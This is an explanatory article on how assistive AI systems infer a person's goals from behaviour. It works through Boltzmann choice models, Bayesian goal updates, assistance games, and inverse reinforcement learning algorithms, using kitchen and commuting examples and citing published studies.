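# Inferring a user's goals from behaviour and helping before being asked

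## The problem of inferring what someone wants from what they do

Goal inference is the task of working out what a person is trying to achieve by watching what they do. An assistive system does this to help, sometimes before the person asks. Household robots, recommendation feeds and software assistants all depend on some form of goal inference, and researchers in artificial intelligence, psychology and economics have worked on parts of the problem.

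Most of the difficulties appear in a simple example. At 8 a.m. a person walks into a kitchen and says nothing. An assistant there, such as a robot that can boil water and handle cups, must work out whether the person wants coffee or tea, and whether to start making it.

Several different things could guide an assistant choosing someone's morning drink. "Make me a coffee" would be a command. "I like coffee better than tea", spoken over dinner last week, is a stated preference, which applies to mornings in general but isn't a request for one now. If the person had both jars in reach yesterday and took the coffee, that was a choice. Coffee on nineteen of the last twenty weekdays is a habit, which can continue after the reason for it has gone. The latent goal behind these is what the person is trying to bring about this morning, which the assistant cannot observe. It may be the taste of coffee,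 or it may be staying awake through a nine o'clock meeting, in which case strong tea would do. The person's wellbeing is a separate matter, since someone who sleeps badly might be better off with neither drink and still want the coffee.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) gave a similar list for AI in general: instructions, intentions, the preferences that behaviour reveals, the preferences a person would ideally have, interests, and values. He argued that behavioural data alone cannot settle which of these a machine should serve, because people can be mistaken in what they do. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes the same point using the example of a click on a link, which may not benefit the person who clicks or reflect what they value.

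### States, actions and rewards

Most of the technical work describes such scenes as a decision process. At each step the world is in a state *s* (kettle cold, person at the counter, 8 a.m.), someone takes an action *a*, and the world moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness. A policy π is a rule for acting, where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that an agent takes action *a* in state *s*. People with different goals act differently, so π(*a* | *s*, *g*) is that probability for a person whose latent goal is *g*. A reward function *R* scores each state or action by how good it is for the person's own goals.

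Rewards arrive over time, and a cup now is usually worth more than a cup in an hour. Discounting expresses this with a number γ between 0 and 1, by which a reward shrinks for every step of waiting, so that a run of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on has the total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose the person wants coffee. Having the cup gives a reward of 10, and grinding, boiling and pouring each give a reward of −1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the total for making it alone is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 7.29 = 4.58. If the assistant has already ground the beans and boiled the water, only the pouring remains and the total is −1 + 9 = 8, so the help is worth 3.42 to this person. Someone who wanted tea would have benefited only from the hot water, and would have had to put the ground coffee away.

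Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that achieves a high total reward. Goal inference works backwards from actions to the goal or reward function behind them. This requires a choice model, which is an assumption about how goals lead to actions. Without one, an action isn't evidence for any particular goal.

### Predicting, inferring and helping

Even if an assistant correctly predicts that a person will pick up the coffee jar, it can't conclude that the person wants coffee, much less that it should reach for the jar first. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) describes predicting behaviour and inferring desires as working in opposite directions. A forward model goes from preferences to the behaviour they produce, while an inverse model goes from behaviour back to needs and desires. *MindZero* (2026) uses one formulation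 to estimate a user's beliefs and goals and a separate one to turn that estimate into help.

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the first gap with an imaginary smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks to match. The owner cannot resist Doritos, so they have always bought just a few small bags. The pantry detects that Doritos are eaten quickly and orders larger bags, then more of them. It predicts the owner's eating very well, but the owner ends up eating far more than they want to. More data would only improve the prediction. To infer what the owner wants, the pantry needs a theory of how wanting leads to eating, just as a submarine's crew needs the physics of sound in water to work out a distance from an echo time.

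Besides the hypothetical pantry, Kleinberg and colleagues describe an audit of Facebook that Agan and colleagues carried out in 2022. Facebook's Feed ranks friends' posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. The auditors found that it ranked posts by friends of another race (in the United States) or religion (in India) systematically lower, even after they allowed for the user's interest in the content. When asked directly, users valued both groups' posts about equally. The proposed explanation is that people scroll on autopilot and the algorithm learned from that behaviour. In a laboratory version of the task, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. Users may have hidden their preferences in the survey, since few people will tell a researcher that they would rather see less of their Black or Muslim friends, but that would not explain the effect of time pressure.

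A model can correctly infer someone's mental state and still wrongly predict what they will do. *SimpleToM* (2024) showed this by having language models read short stories and answer two-option questions, first about whether a character was aware of some fact and then about what the character would do. The larger models, including GPT-5, were generally good at the first kind of question but did at least 30% worse on the second. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the size of the gap describes only past models.

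The gap between predicting what people will do and helping them can be even wider. In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) measure a robot's usefulness as the extra value of the goals a person achieves, minus any extra effort, compared with what would have happened without the robot. They tested two published systems, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, which learn a household's routines and move objects to where people will need them. Against a fixed record of household activity, the systems reached F1 scores of 0.63 and 0.68. (F1 combines the share of a system's predictions that were right with the share of real events it caught, and 1 is perfect.) In a simulation where the user could accept a move, undo it or put the object somewhere else, the scores fell to 0.22 and 0.002, and STREAK added net extra actions equal to about 1.6 times the user's original workload.

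The simulated user was a language model, so the exact figures would probably differ in a real home. But the scores still fell to 0.26 and 0.30 with a simpler scripted user, who carried on with the day and fetched things from wherever the robot had left them. Each wrong move changes the room, so the robot then has to predict from a room unlike those it learned from.

Help can also suit what someone is doing without serving their reason for doing it. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a student who has ChatGPT complete her homework. A system that learns from this will offer to do more homework, although she wants to master the subject and is short of time because of other commitments. Their system, Dawn, connects observations of computer use over several days to guess at the user's motives, then proposes actions based on those guesses. Twelve participants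 gave 140 ratings over 35 tasks, and they rated these actions significantly better at meeting their underlying needs, with no loss of immediate usefulness. On a scale from −3 to 3, raters scored the guesses higher than an earlier method's for depth (1.17 against −0.37) but slightly lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72).

### From plan recognition to language models

The oldest line of work is plan recognition, in which a program compares observed actions with a set of known plans and picks the most likely one. By 1997 researchers had applied probabilistic versions to drivers in traffic and to players of a multi-user computer game. Designers were also imagining interface agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. Mark Weiser's 1991 essay *The Computer for the 21st Century* describes an alarm clock that senses its owner stirring and offers coffee. In *Creating General User Models from Computer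 Use* (2025), Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues still count this scene among the field's unfulfilled visions.

Microsoft began its Lumière project in 1993. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) distinguished a user's goals, which are the tasks in focus, from the user's needs, which are the information or automated actions that would get those tasks done with less time or effort. The researchers first tested whether human experts could infer a user's goals and offer help. The experts sat in a separate room, watched the screen of someone working in the Excel spreadsheet program, and typed advice that the user believed came from an experimental help system. They could identify the user's goals but were typically unsure of them. When their advice was bad, users still took it seriously and began trying out whatever feature it mentioned, which falsely confirmed the expert's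 guess. A similar loop, in which help alters the behaviour that later serves as evidence, undermined the household robots in Patel and Chernova's simulation.

The Lumière prototype covered about 40 problems an Excel user might have. It computed a probability for each from signs such as the user searching several menus and then pausing. It offered help when the probability that the user needed it passed a threshold, which the user could adjust. If the user ignored the help window, the window closed after a brief apology. In January 1997 Microsoft shipped a descendant of the prototype as the Office Assistant in Office 97. The Assistant covered thousands of goals but kept no lasting profile of the user's skill. Unlike the prototype, it showed the results of its inference only when users asked for help.

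In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, Russell (1998) posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning, which is to find the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time and a model of its surroundings. This requires more than picking a plan from a list. A reward function can express how much someone prefers one outcome to another, and it often remains a useful guide when the surroundings change.

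*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2006) combined inferring a user's goal and helping with it in a single model. Fern and colleagues objected that popular plan-recognition methods did not represent cost or reward, and so could not specify what a program should do once it had recognised a goal. In their model, the user's goal is a hidden part of the state. The assistant watches each of the user's actions, updates its probabilities over the possible goals, and picks the action with the lowest expected cost, which is often to do nothing.

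Twelve people tried the assistant in a simulated kitchen with seven recipes. With its help, they needed about 60% as many actions as an ideal cook working alone. This comparison understates the help, since real people waste steps. The assistant tended to wait because many recipes shared ingredients and a wrong guess meant the user had to put something back on the shelf. In earlier informal trials, participants had changed their minds halfway through, as people do in real kitchens, so the experimenters assigned the goals.

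Lumière and Fern's assistant both chose among goals listed in advance. Language models removed that limit. In a paper published 27 years after the Lumière paper, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues feed screenshots of a person's computer use to a model that writes plain statements about the person, attaches a confidence to each, and revises them as more screenshots arrive. After a wedding invitation appeared on the first author's screen, an assistant built on this model found a place to rent a suit within his budget without being asked. Eighteen participants judged statements drawn from their own email to be 76% accurate overall, and 100% accurate where the model's confidence was highest. Five people tried the full assistant for five days, and two asked to keep it. Companies now sell assistants that volunteer help in a similar way.

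### How much the assistant knows at the start

Patel and Chernova sort robot assistance into three levels by what information the robot lacks. At level 0, reactive assistance, both the goal and the user's way of acting are known. At level 1, collaborative assistance, the goal is known but the robot must learn how the user pursues it. At level 2, unprompted assistance, the robot must infer both from the current state and past behaviour.

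The kitchen at 8 a.m. is a level 2 problem. Patel and Chernova also use the example of an 8 a.m. coffee to show the limits of systems that infer a person's goal only from their current actions. Such a system cannot have the coffee ready on time, or know about the cream and sugar before the person adds them. A system that has learned the person's habit can do both, but it will also make coffee on a morning when the person wants tea.

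### A fixed goal with learned content beneath it

A robot that watches a person's morning routine can infer that the person wants coffee, but it should not come to want coffee itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this example and proposes giving the robot a single fixed objective, which is to maximise reward for the human. The robot gets better at this as it learns what the human's reward function is. The result is an assistance game, in which the person and the robot share one reward function that only the person knows at the start.

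This gives a design with two layers. The top-level goal, satisfying the user, stays fixed. The assistant learns everything beneath it, for example that this person drinks coffee on working days, that coffee takes beans, and that there should therefore be beans in the cupboard by Sunday night. Keeping beans in the cupboard is a subgoal that matters only while the person drinks coffee. If the person switches to tea, the lower layer can change without changing the top-level goal.

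An assistant that aims to satisfy what a person wants needs some way to measure whether it has done so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could write the human's actual reward into their robot's objective because they were defining a game. An assistant in a real kitchen can't observe that reward and has to use a proxy, such as a rating, a thank-you or an empty cup.

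## From one action to a probability over goals

Goal inference is easiest when an assistant's designers have listed the possible goals in advance. In the kitchen there are two, coffee and tea, and the person has just walked to the coffee grinder. To calculate the probability of each goal after this move, the assistant needs estimates of how likely each goal was beforehand and how likely a person with each goal would be to make the move.

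### A model of noisy choice

Write *Q*(*a*, *g*) for the value of action *a* to a person with goal *g*, meaning the total reward they can expect if they take that action now and carry on towards the goal. A perfectly rational person would always take the action with the highest value. Real people are less consistent, so the standard choice model makes better actions more likely without making them certain. Researchers call it the Boltzmann model, or noisy rationality:

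P(*a* | *g*) = exp(β *Q*(*a*, *g*)) / Σ exp(β *Q*(*a′*, *g*))

The sum runs over every action *a′* available to the person, so the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and at very high β the person almost always takes the best one.

Suppose each step in the kitchen has a reward of −1. Making coffee takes three steps if the person starts at the grinder, and five if they start at the kettle and have to double back. For someone who wants coffee, going to the grinder first has a value of −3 and going to the kettle first has a value of −5. For someone who wants tea, the values are swapped, because going to the grinder adds two steps. We can ignore the reward for the drink, because adding the same amount to both actions' values doesn't change the probabilities.

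With β = 1, a person who wants coffee goes to the grinder with probability e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁵) = 0.88, and a person who wants tea does so with probability 0.12. Bayes' rule runs this backwards. It multiplies each goal's prior probability by the probability of the observed action under that goal, then rescales the results to add up to 1:

P(*g* | *a*) ∝ P(*a* | *g*) P(*g*)

If coffee and tea were equally likely at the start, one move to the grinder raises the probability of coffee to 0.88. This multiplies the odds on coffee by 0.88/0.12, or about 7.4. A second, independent move like it multiplies the odds by 7.4 again, to about 55 to 1, which is a probability of 0.98. But two steps of the same walk are closer to one choice than two, so an assistant that treats them as independent will be overconfident.

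A lower β weakens the evidence. At β = 0.5, the probability of coffee is only 0.73 after the first move and 0.88 after the second. But β has meaning only relative to the scale of the rewards. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) points out that only the product of β and the reward scale can be inferred from choices, so halving β has the same effect as halving the penalty for every step.

An assistant can also estimate β along with the goal. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a robot that keeps a probability for every pairing of a β with a goal and updates them all each time a person moves. β then measures confidence in the model. If someone in a shop walks in a way that doesn't fit any of the listed destinations, the pairings with low β become more probable, and the robot's predictions spread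 out towards random movement. This would also help in the kitchen, where the person may have a goal that isn't on the list, such as feeding the cat.

The same calculation can run on a stream of small movements. The system in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) scores each push of a control by the angle between its direction and the direction of each possible goal. The system was calibrated on 1,968 cursor paths with known goals. On 194 other paths, it identified the right goal 74.6% of the time a quarter of the way along, 91.2% at the halfway point and 98.7% at three quarters. It was least accurate early in the path, when help would have saved the most effort.

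The Boltzmann formula can be justified by deriving it from assumptions about how people choose. If people judge each option's value with a random error drawn from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, and then pick whichever looks best, their choices follow the formula exactly. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* lists several other sets of assumptions that lead to the same formula.

It also describes a flaw in the Boltzmann model. The ratio between the probabilities of two options never depends on what else is available, so near-duplicates distort the result. In the paper's example, paraphrases of one response together get about 91% of the probability, leaving 9% for the only really different response. Adding a second, identical kettle to the kitchen has a similar effect. The model then gives a tea drinker an even lower probability of walking to the grinder, so after one move there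 the probability of coffee is 0.93 instead of 0.88, although nothing relevant has changed. Grouping near-identical options before applying the formula largely fixes this.

### Where habits enter

So far, the two drinks have started with equal probabilities. If a person had coffee on nineteen of the last twenty weekdays, the assistant has reason to start coffee at 0.95. A move to the grinder then raises this to 0.99. If the person goes to the kettle instead, the probability of coffee falls to 0.72, and tea becomes more likely only after a second independent move towards it, which lowers coffee to 0.26. With a β of 0.5, the first move to the kettle would leave coffee at 0.87.

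Navigation software has long used priors of this kind. *Discriminatively Learning Inverse Optimal Control Models for Predicting Human Intentions* (Gaurav and Ziebart, 2019) describes an earlier system, Predestination, which predicted where a driver was heading from their past destinations and current route. People also seem to combine expectation with observation. In the experiment in *What Are They Up To?*, prior expectations and visual information interacted when people judged an intention, and how they interacted depended on the type of intention.

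However, a person may walk to the grinder out of habit even when they don't want coffee. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) suggests a model in which a person sometimes follows a default routine and otherwise chooses by the Boltzmann rule. Suppose that half the time this person's routine takes them to the grinder, whatever they want to drink. With an even prior, the probability of coffee after a move to the grinder is now only 0.63, because a tea drinker following the routine would do the same. The probability of tea after a move to the kettle is still 0.88, because the routine never leads there. Treating the habit as a routine therefore makes the usual action weaker evidence, whereas treating it as a prior over goals makes the assistant more confident that the person wants coffee. An assistant with only a record of past mornings may not be able to tell which kind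 of habit the person has.

### How people read goals from movement

The model above is partly a theory of how people understand each other. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested it with animations of a dot moving through a simple maze. They told participants that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked places, A, B or C. In the first experiment, 16 people watched 99 clips. Each clip paused partway so they could rate how likely each destination was. In the second, another 16 people saw longer paths and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw complete journeys and predicted which route the same alien would take from a new starting point.

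Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings with four models. Three used noisy choice and Bayes' rule but differed in the kinds of goals they allowed. The fourth was a shortcut that considered only the latest move. The table gives the correlation between each model and people's judgements, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Goal so far | Earlier goal, in hindsight | Route from a new start |
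|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A final goal with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The shortcut did almost as well as the best model in the first two experiments, because on most paths the latest move is toward the goal. It failed on clips where the latest moves were ambiguous but the earlier ones weren't. In some of these, the alien walked around a wall that had a gap in it. Viewers then rated A nearly twice as likely as B, since an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap. How strongly an action supports a goal depends on what else the person could have done, and the Boltzmann formula accounts for this by dividing by a sum over all the available actions.

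The fixed-goal model matched people best with β at 0.5, whereas the changing-goal model did so with β at 2. The fixed-goal model allowed only one goal, so it could account for a detour only as noise. An assistant will likewise treat purposeful behaviour as carelessness if the user's goal is missing from its list.

This is good evidence that people's judgements resemble Bayesian inference, at least in mazes and for small groups recruited at one university. Baker and colleagues scored the models by their agreement with viewers, so the results don't show whether the judgements are correct. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) also supports the resemblance, in a richer setting. Its 60 participants saw an agent's first move on an arrangement of coloured blocks and judged which of two final arrangements it intended. On other trials they saw the starting and final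 arrangements and judged which move had come first. A model called GenEA matched their answers with a correlation of 0.88, significantly better than any alternative.

### Combining actions with what the person says

People often talk while they act, and they leave out what the listener can work out from watching. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, a system that infers goals from both words and actions. For every possible goal, CLIPS computes a joint plan for the person and the assistant, with Boltzmann choice over their actions. It then selects a few steps from the plan that the person might mention. A language model scores how likely the person's actual words are as a request for those steps. CLIPS multiplies this score by the probability of the person's actions under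 the same plan, then applies Bayes' rule to get the probability of each goal.

In the kitchen, the person might walk to the grinder and say "Could you get the pot?" while a coffee pot and a teapot stand on the shelf. The words are equally likely under both goals, so the probability of coffee stays at 0.88, and this is also the probability that the person wants the coffee pot. If the person had used a phrase that is three times as likely when making tea as when making coffee, the probability of coffee would have dropped to 0.71.

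CLIPS counts only the person's moves, not its own, as evidence about the goal. Otherwise, if it had stood still so far, it would treat its stillness as part of a shared plan and mistakenly conclude that the person wants something that requires no help.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles in which a player wants one of four gems, often behind locked doors that open with keys of the same colour. In one puzzle the player asks for a red key when there are three, and CLIPS works out the right one from where the player is going. In another the player asks for one red key but needs two, and CLIPS fetches both. On average it gave the correct gem a probability of 0.74. This fell to 0.55 with the words alone and to 0.31 with the movements alone, hardly better than the 0.25 that each gem started with. A hundred human raters, who each judged 15 puzzles, averaged 0.67, and CLIPS's goal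 judgements correlated with theirs at 0.93.

The researchers deliberately included ambiguous instructions in these puzzles, so the benefit of combining words and movements may be smaller in everyday use. They found the same ordering in a household simulator, though, with 0.63 for CLIPS, 0.37 for words alone and 0.25 for movements alone. In one of the household problems, a person lays three plates and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant has to infer that they want three of each. CLIPS also checks every goal and plan one by one, which becomes impractical when there are very many.

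### When the person is mistaken about the world

Everything so far assumes that the person knows where things are in the kitchen. Suppose a guest thinks the tea is in the tin beside the grinder, when it is next to the kettle. The grinder then seems to the guest like the best place to start for either drink, so walking there is equally likely under both goals, and the probability of coffee should stay at 0.5. An assistant that assumes the guest knows where everything is will put it at 0.88. More observations of the same kind will only make the assistant more confident, because it misinterprets each one in the same way.

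In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), Reddy, Dragan and Levine proposed learning a person's beliefs about how actions affect the world before inferring their goals. Their method first observes the person performing tasks with known goals and finds beliefs under which that behaviour would have been close to optimal. It then uses those beliefs to interpret what the person does when the goal is unknown. In a simulated grid world, standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the rewards of a user with false beliefs, but the same algorithm succeeded when given the learned beliefs.

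The method needs several known tasks. With only one, anything the person does could be explained by a belief that every action leads straight to the target. Estimating beliefs and rewards together from the same behaviour is even harder, and formal proofs show why.

Reddy and colleagues also tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Players tended to crash, as though they underestimated gravity. The physics that best explained their play ran slower than the real game. For each command, the assistant worked out where the player expected the craft to go and chose the action that would actually take it there. This significantly increased the rate of successful landings and significantly reduced the rate of crashes. Players' agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to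 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

The better landings don't prove that the method found the players' true beliefs, which nobody can observe directly. Assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might make landing easier whatever the player believes. The learned physics had at most seven adjustable numbers, and a model of a person's beliefs about a kitchen would need far more.

Forgetting can have similar effects. Someone may walk to an empty coffee tin because they forgot finishing the coffee yesterday. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models seemingly irrational behaviour as sensible behaviour given an imperfect memory, and estimates the state of that memory as the person acts. It still assumes that the person understands how the world works, so it covers forgetting but not the guest's kind of mistake.

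### Testing the choice model on real behaviour

Bayes' rule gives correct answers only if the choice model is right. Gaurav and Ziebart note that a model fitted to a small amount of data can predict movements fairly well and still estimate the probabilities of goals poorly. They instead trained a model to maximise the probability of the correct goal. In a task where people reached for objects, it gave the true goal as much probability halfway through the movement as the usual kind of model did after 70% of it.

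Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, tested choice models more directly. To train an assistant for Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks, they needed a realistic model of a human builder. They recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions, with the target house shown as a transparent blueprint. Half the sessions included an experienced human helper.

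The researchers then compared eight models of the builder. Two used reinforcement learning to find actions that maximise reward, and one of these, PPO, approximates Boltzmann choice. Three imitated the recorded players, and the other three combined imitation with planning. The researchers measured prediction by cross entropy, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the action the player took, so a lower score means better prediction. The table shows the scores for people building alone, and how much of a house each model completed compared with real players.

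| Builder | Cross entropy | % built after 5 min | % built after 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising (PPO) | 12.23 | 96 | 100 |
| Reward-maximising (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97 | 100 |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17 | 71 |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 44 | 91 |
| Real players | – | 42 | 95 |

Assuming natural logarithms, a score of 1.89 means that the model typically gave the player's real action a probability of about 15%. AlphaZero typically gave it about 0.1%, and PPO about one in 200,000. Guessing evenly across the game's roughly 20,000 possible actions would score 9.9, so PPO did worse than guessing because it confidently predicted the wrong actions.

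One likely reason is that the reward depended only on whether each block was correct, so a builder had little reason to finish one wall before starting the next. People probably do work in some such order. Lowering β would have made PPO's predictions less confident, but it would have done so by adding random errors, and people depart from the optimum in systematic ways.

An imitation model learns such patterns, and its predictions can also be used in Bayes' rule as long as the training data is labelled with each person's goal. But small errors accumulate as the model acts, which is probably why the imitators built so slowly. Imitation also needs records of people pursuing goals like the one in question, whereas assuming rationality gives predictions even for a kitchen that no one has observed. Combining imitation with planning slightly reduced accuracy but produced builders that worked at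 about human speed. The data came from only five people, so the exact scores could easily change, but the gap between the reward-maximisers and the rest is too large to be explained by the small sample.

Another approach still assumes that people pursue rewards but models their planning more realistically. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people add up rewards over the whole future. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, let how far ahead a person looks vary with the situation. Their model combines several planners that share one reward function but count rewards over different numbers of steps, and the mix of planners changes from moment to moment. They fitted the model to the behaviour of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway, then tested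 it on situations not used in the fitting.

The model's most probable action matched the person's actual action 64.7% of the time in the road crossing, compared with 54.9% for the standard method. On the highway, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%. Part of the gain came from limiting foresight. A version with a single fixed planning depth reached 61.0% in the crossing and 65.4% on the highway, and one that could change its mix of depths only between episodes reached 61.7% and 67.5%. When a vehicle was near, the model gave more weight to short-sighted planners for pedestrians and to far-sighted ones for drivers.

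Plain imitation still predicted best, at 68.9% and 79.4%, and on the highway a simple rule based on the time left before a collision did equally well. Neither method estimates what the person wants, though. The rewards that Kim and colleagues' model learned correlated with the standard method's at an average of about 0.75 in the road crossing and 0.86 on the highway, nearly as closely as repeated runs of a single method correlate with each other. More realistic foresight improved the predictions of what people would do but left the estimate of what they wanted much the same.

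## Recovering a reward function from observed behaviour

An assistant can use a list of possible goals to infer whether someone wants coffee or tea. Such a list is little help with someone who drives to work each morning by either a fast toll road or a slow free one, because the destination is always the same. The assistant needs to know how much money this person would give up to save time. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can estimate this because it treats the reward function itself as the unknown.

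A reward function could give every situation its own number, which leaves far too many possibilities to search. Most methods therefore describe each situation by a few features, such as minutes spent and dollars paid, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(*s*) = w₁φ₁(*s*) + w₂φ₂(*s*) + …

The designer chooses the features φ, and the algorithm estimates the weights w. If the person takes the toll road for the view, but the designer didn't include views as a feature, the algorithm will probably attribute the choice to saving time.

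### Two weights from two pairs of routes

Suppose route A is 15 minutes faster than route B but costs $4 more, and the person takes A on 73% of days. Under the Boltzmann choice model, with β absorbed into the weights, the logarithm of the odds equals the difference in reward between the two routes. Here ln(0.73/0.27) is about 1. If w_t is the value of a minute saved and w_m is the cost of a dollar spent, then

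15w_t − 4w_m = 1

This is one equation with two unknowns. Weights of 0.12 and 0.2 satisfy it, and would mean that the person values an hour at $36. Weights of 0.6 and 2 also satisfy it, but would mean $18. Any value above $16 is possible, and observing the same choice for another year would only make the estimate of the 73% more precise.

Now suppose that on another trip the faster route saves 10 minutes for $4, and the person takes each route equally often:

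10w_t − 4w_m = 0

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 5w_t = 1, so w_t = 0.2 and w_m = 0.5. A minute is worth 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 dollars, so an hour is worth $24. The second pair alone gives the $24, since this person is indifferent between 10 minutes and $4. The first pair is needed only to find the size of the weights. If both weights were ten times larger, an hour would still be worth $24, but the person would take the faster route in the first pair almost every day.

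A real journey involves a long series of choices, each affecting the ones after it. The main IRL algorithms all handle such sequences, but they differ in how well they assume people choose.

### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

The first IRL algorithms appeared in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000). They take a model of how actions change the world and a policy that they assume is optimal, and they return a reward function. The simplest version gives each state its own reward, whatever the person does there. The current state's reward is then the same for every action, so an action can only be better than another because of where it leads. If *a*\* is the action the person takes in state *s*, the policy is optimal exactly when

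Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*\*) V(*s′*) ≥ Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) V(*s′*)

for every state *s* and every other action *a*. The sums run over the possible next states *s′*, and V(*s′*) is the total discounted reward the person can expect from *s′* onwards if they carry on with the same policy. V is a linear function of the unknown rewards, so each observed action gives a set of linear inequalities that the rewards must satisfy.

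For a driver who always takes route A in the first pair, the inequality is 15w_t ≥ 4w_m, so an hour is worth at least $16 to them. But setting both weights to zero also satisfies the inequality, because if nothing matters then every route is optimal. Ng and Russell therefore broke the tie by choosing the reward function that makes the observed actions better than the alternatives by the widest margin. With a limit on the size of the rewards, this becomes a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

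The tie-breaker can lead to conclusions well beyond what the evidence supports. If each weight must lie between 0 and 1, the margin 15w_t − 4w_m is largest when w_t = 1 and w_m = 0. The method would select these weights, which imply that the driver doesn't care about money at all, although the driver has only shown that 15 minutes are worth at least $4.

Inconsistent behaviour is a bigger problem. A perfect optimiser would alternate between two routes only if they were equally good. If we assume that the person who takes A on 73% of days is a perfect optimiser, their choices imply that an hour is worth $16. The second pair of routes implies $24. The weights on time and money must both be zero to fit both pairs.

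### Matching feature totals

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aimed for something easier than recovering the true reward function. They wanted an agent that would do as well as the person it learned from, judged by that person's own unknown rewards. Their method relies on the features' expected discounted totals under a policy π:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

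Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a policy is the sum of these totals, each multiplied by its weight. An agent that matches the person's totals therefore earns the same reward as the person, whatever the weights are. For example, if someone else's trips take as many minutes and cost as many dollars as yours, they do exactly as well as you, whether you value an hour at $18 or $36.

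The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and finds the weights that make the demonstrator better than that policy by the widest margin. It then uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, adds it to a collection with the earlier policies, and looks for new weights that make the demonstrator better than every policy in the collection. It stops when no weights make the demonstrator better by more than a small amount ε. Some mixture of the collected policies then performs within ε of the demonstrator. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features. They also warned that the weights the algorithm finds may not be the demonstrator's real ones.

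They tested the algorithm in a driving simulator where the car always went faster than the traffic. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm reproduced all five recognisably. Two of the styles involved equally frequent collisions. In one, the driver stayed off the road on the right but came back onto it to hit cars. In the other, the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored other cars. The weights learned for the first style rewarded collisions more than being in any lane. For the second, the weight was 0.81 on the middle lane and 0.01 on collisions. The algorithm seems to have distinguished a driver who wanted to crash from one who didn't care, presumably because the first kept leaving an empty verge to hit cars. But this was a small demonstration, and the experimenters picked each final policy by inspecting the candidates.

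### Maximum entropy

Many different policies can produce the same feature totals, especially when the person's behaviour is imperfect. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed choosing the one that assumes the least. Of all the probability distributions over complete paths that match the observed totals, their method selects the one with the highest entropy, which means the most evenly spread. When actions have certain outcomes, this distribution is

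P(ζ) = exp(w · f_ζ) / Z

where ζ is a path, f_ζ is the list of its feature totals, and Z is the sum of exp(w · f) over all paths. This is the Boltzmann model applied to whole paths instead of single actions. The best weights are the ones that make the observed paths most probable, and the algorithm finds them by climbing the gradient of the log-probability:

gradient = observed feature totals − expected feature totals

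The expected totals are those the model predicts with its current weights. If real drivers pay less in tolls than the model predicts, the next step increases the model's penalty for tolls. The weights stop changing when the predicted totals match the observed ones.

With both weights at zero, the model predicts an even split in each of the two pairs of routes, which is already correct for the second pair. In the first, the person takes A 23 percentage points more often than predicted, so the observed trips save an average of 0.23 × 15 = 3.45 more minutes than predicted and cost 0.23 × 4 = 0.92 more dollars. With a step size of 0.01, the value of a minute rises to 0.0345 and the cost of a dollar becomes −0.0092, which would mean the person slightly prefers to pay more. The model now predicts the faster route 64% of the time in the first pair and 59% in the second. The 59% is too high, and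 correcting it soon pushes the cost of a dollar back up. The weights eventually settle at 0.2 for a minute and 0.5 for a dollar.

A road network has too many paths to list, so the algorithm works backwards from the destination, adding up the exponentiated rewards of every path there from each point. This gives the probability of each turn. The algorithm then works forwards from the start to calculate the expected number of times a driver uses each road.

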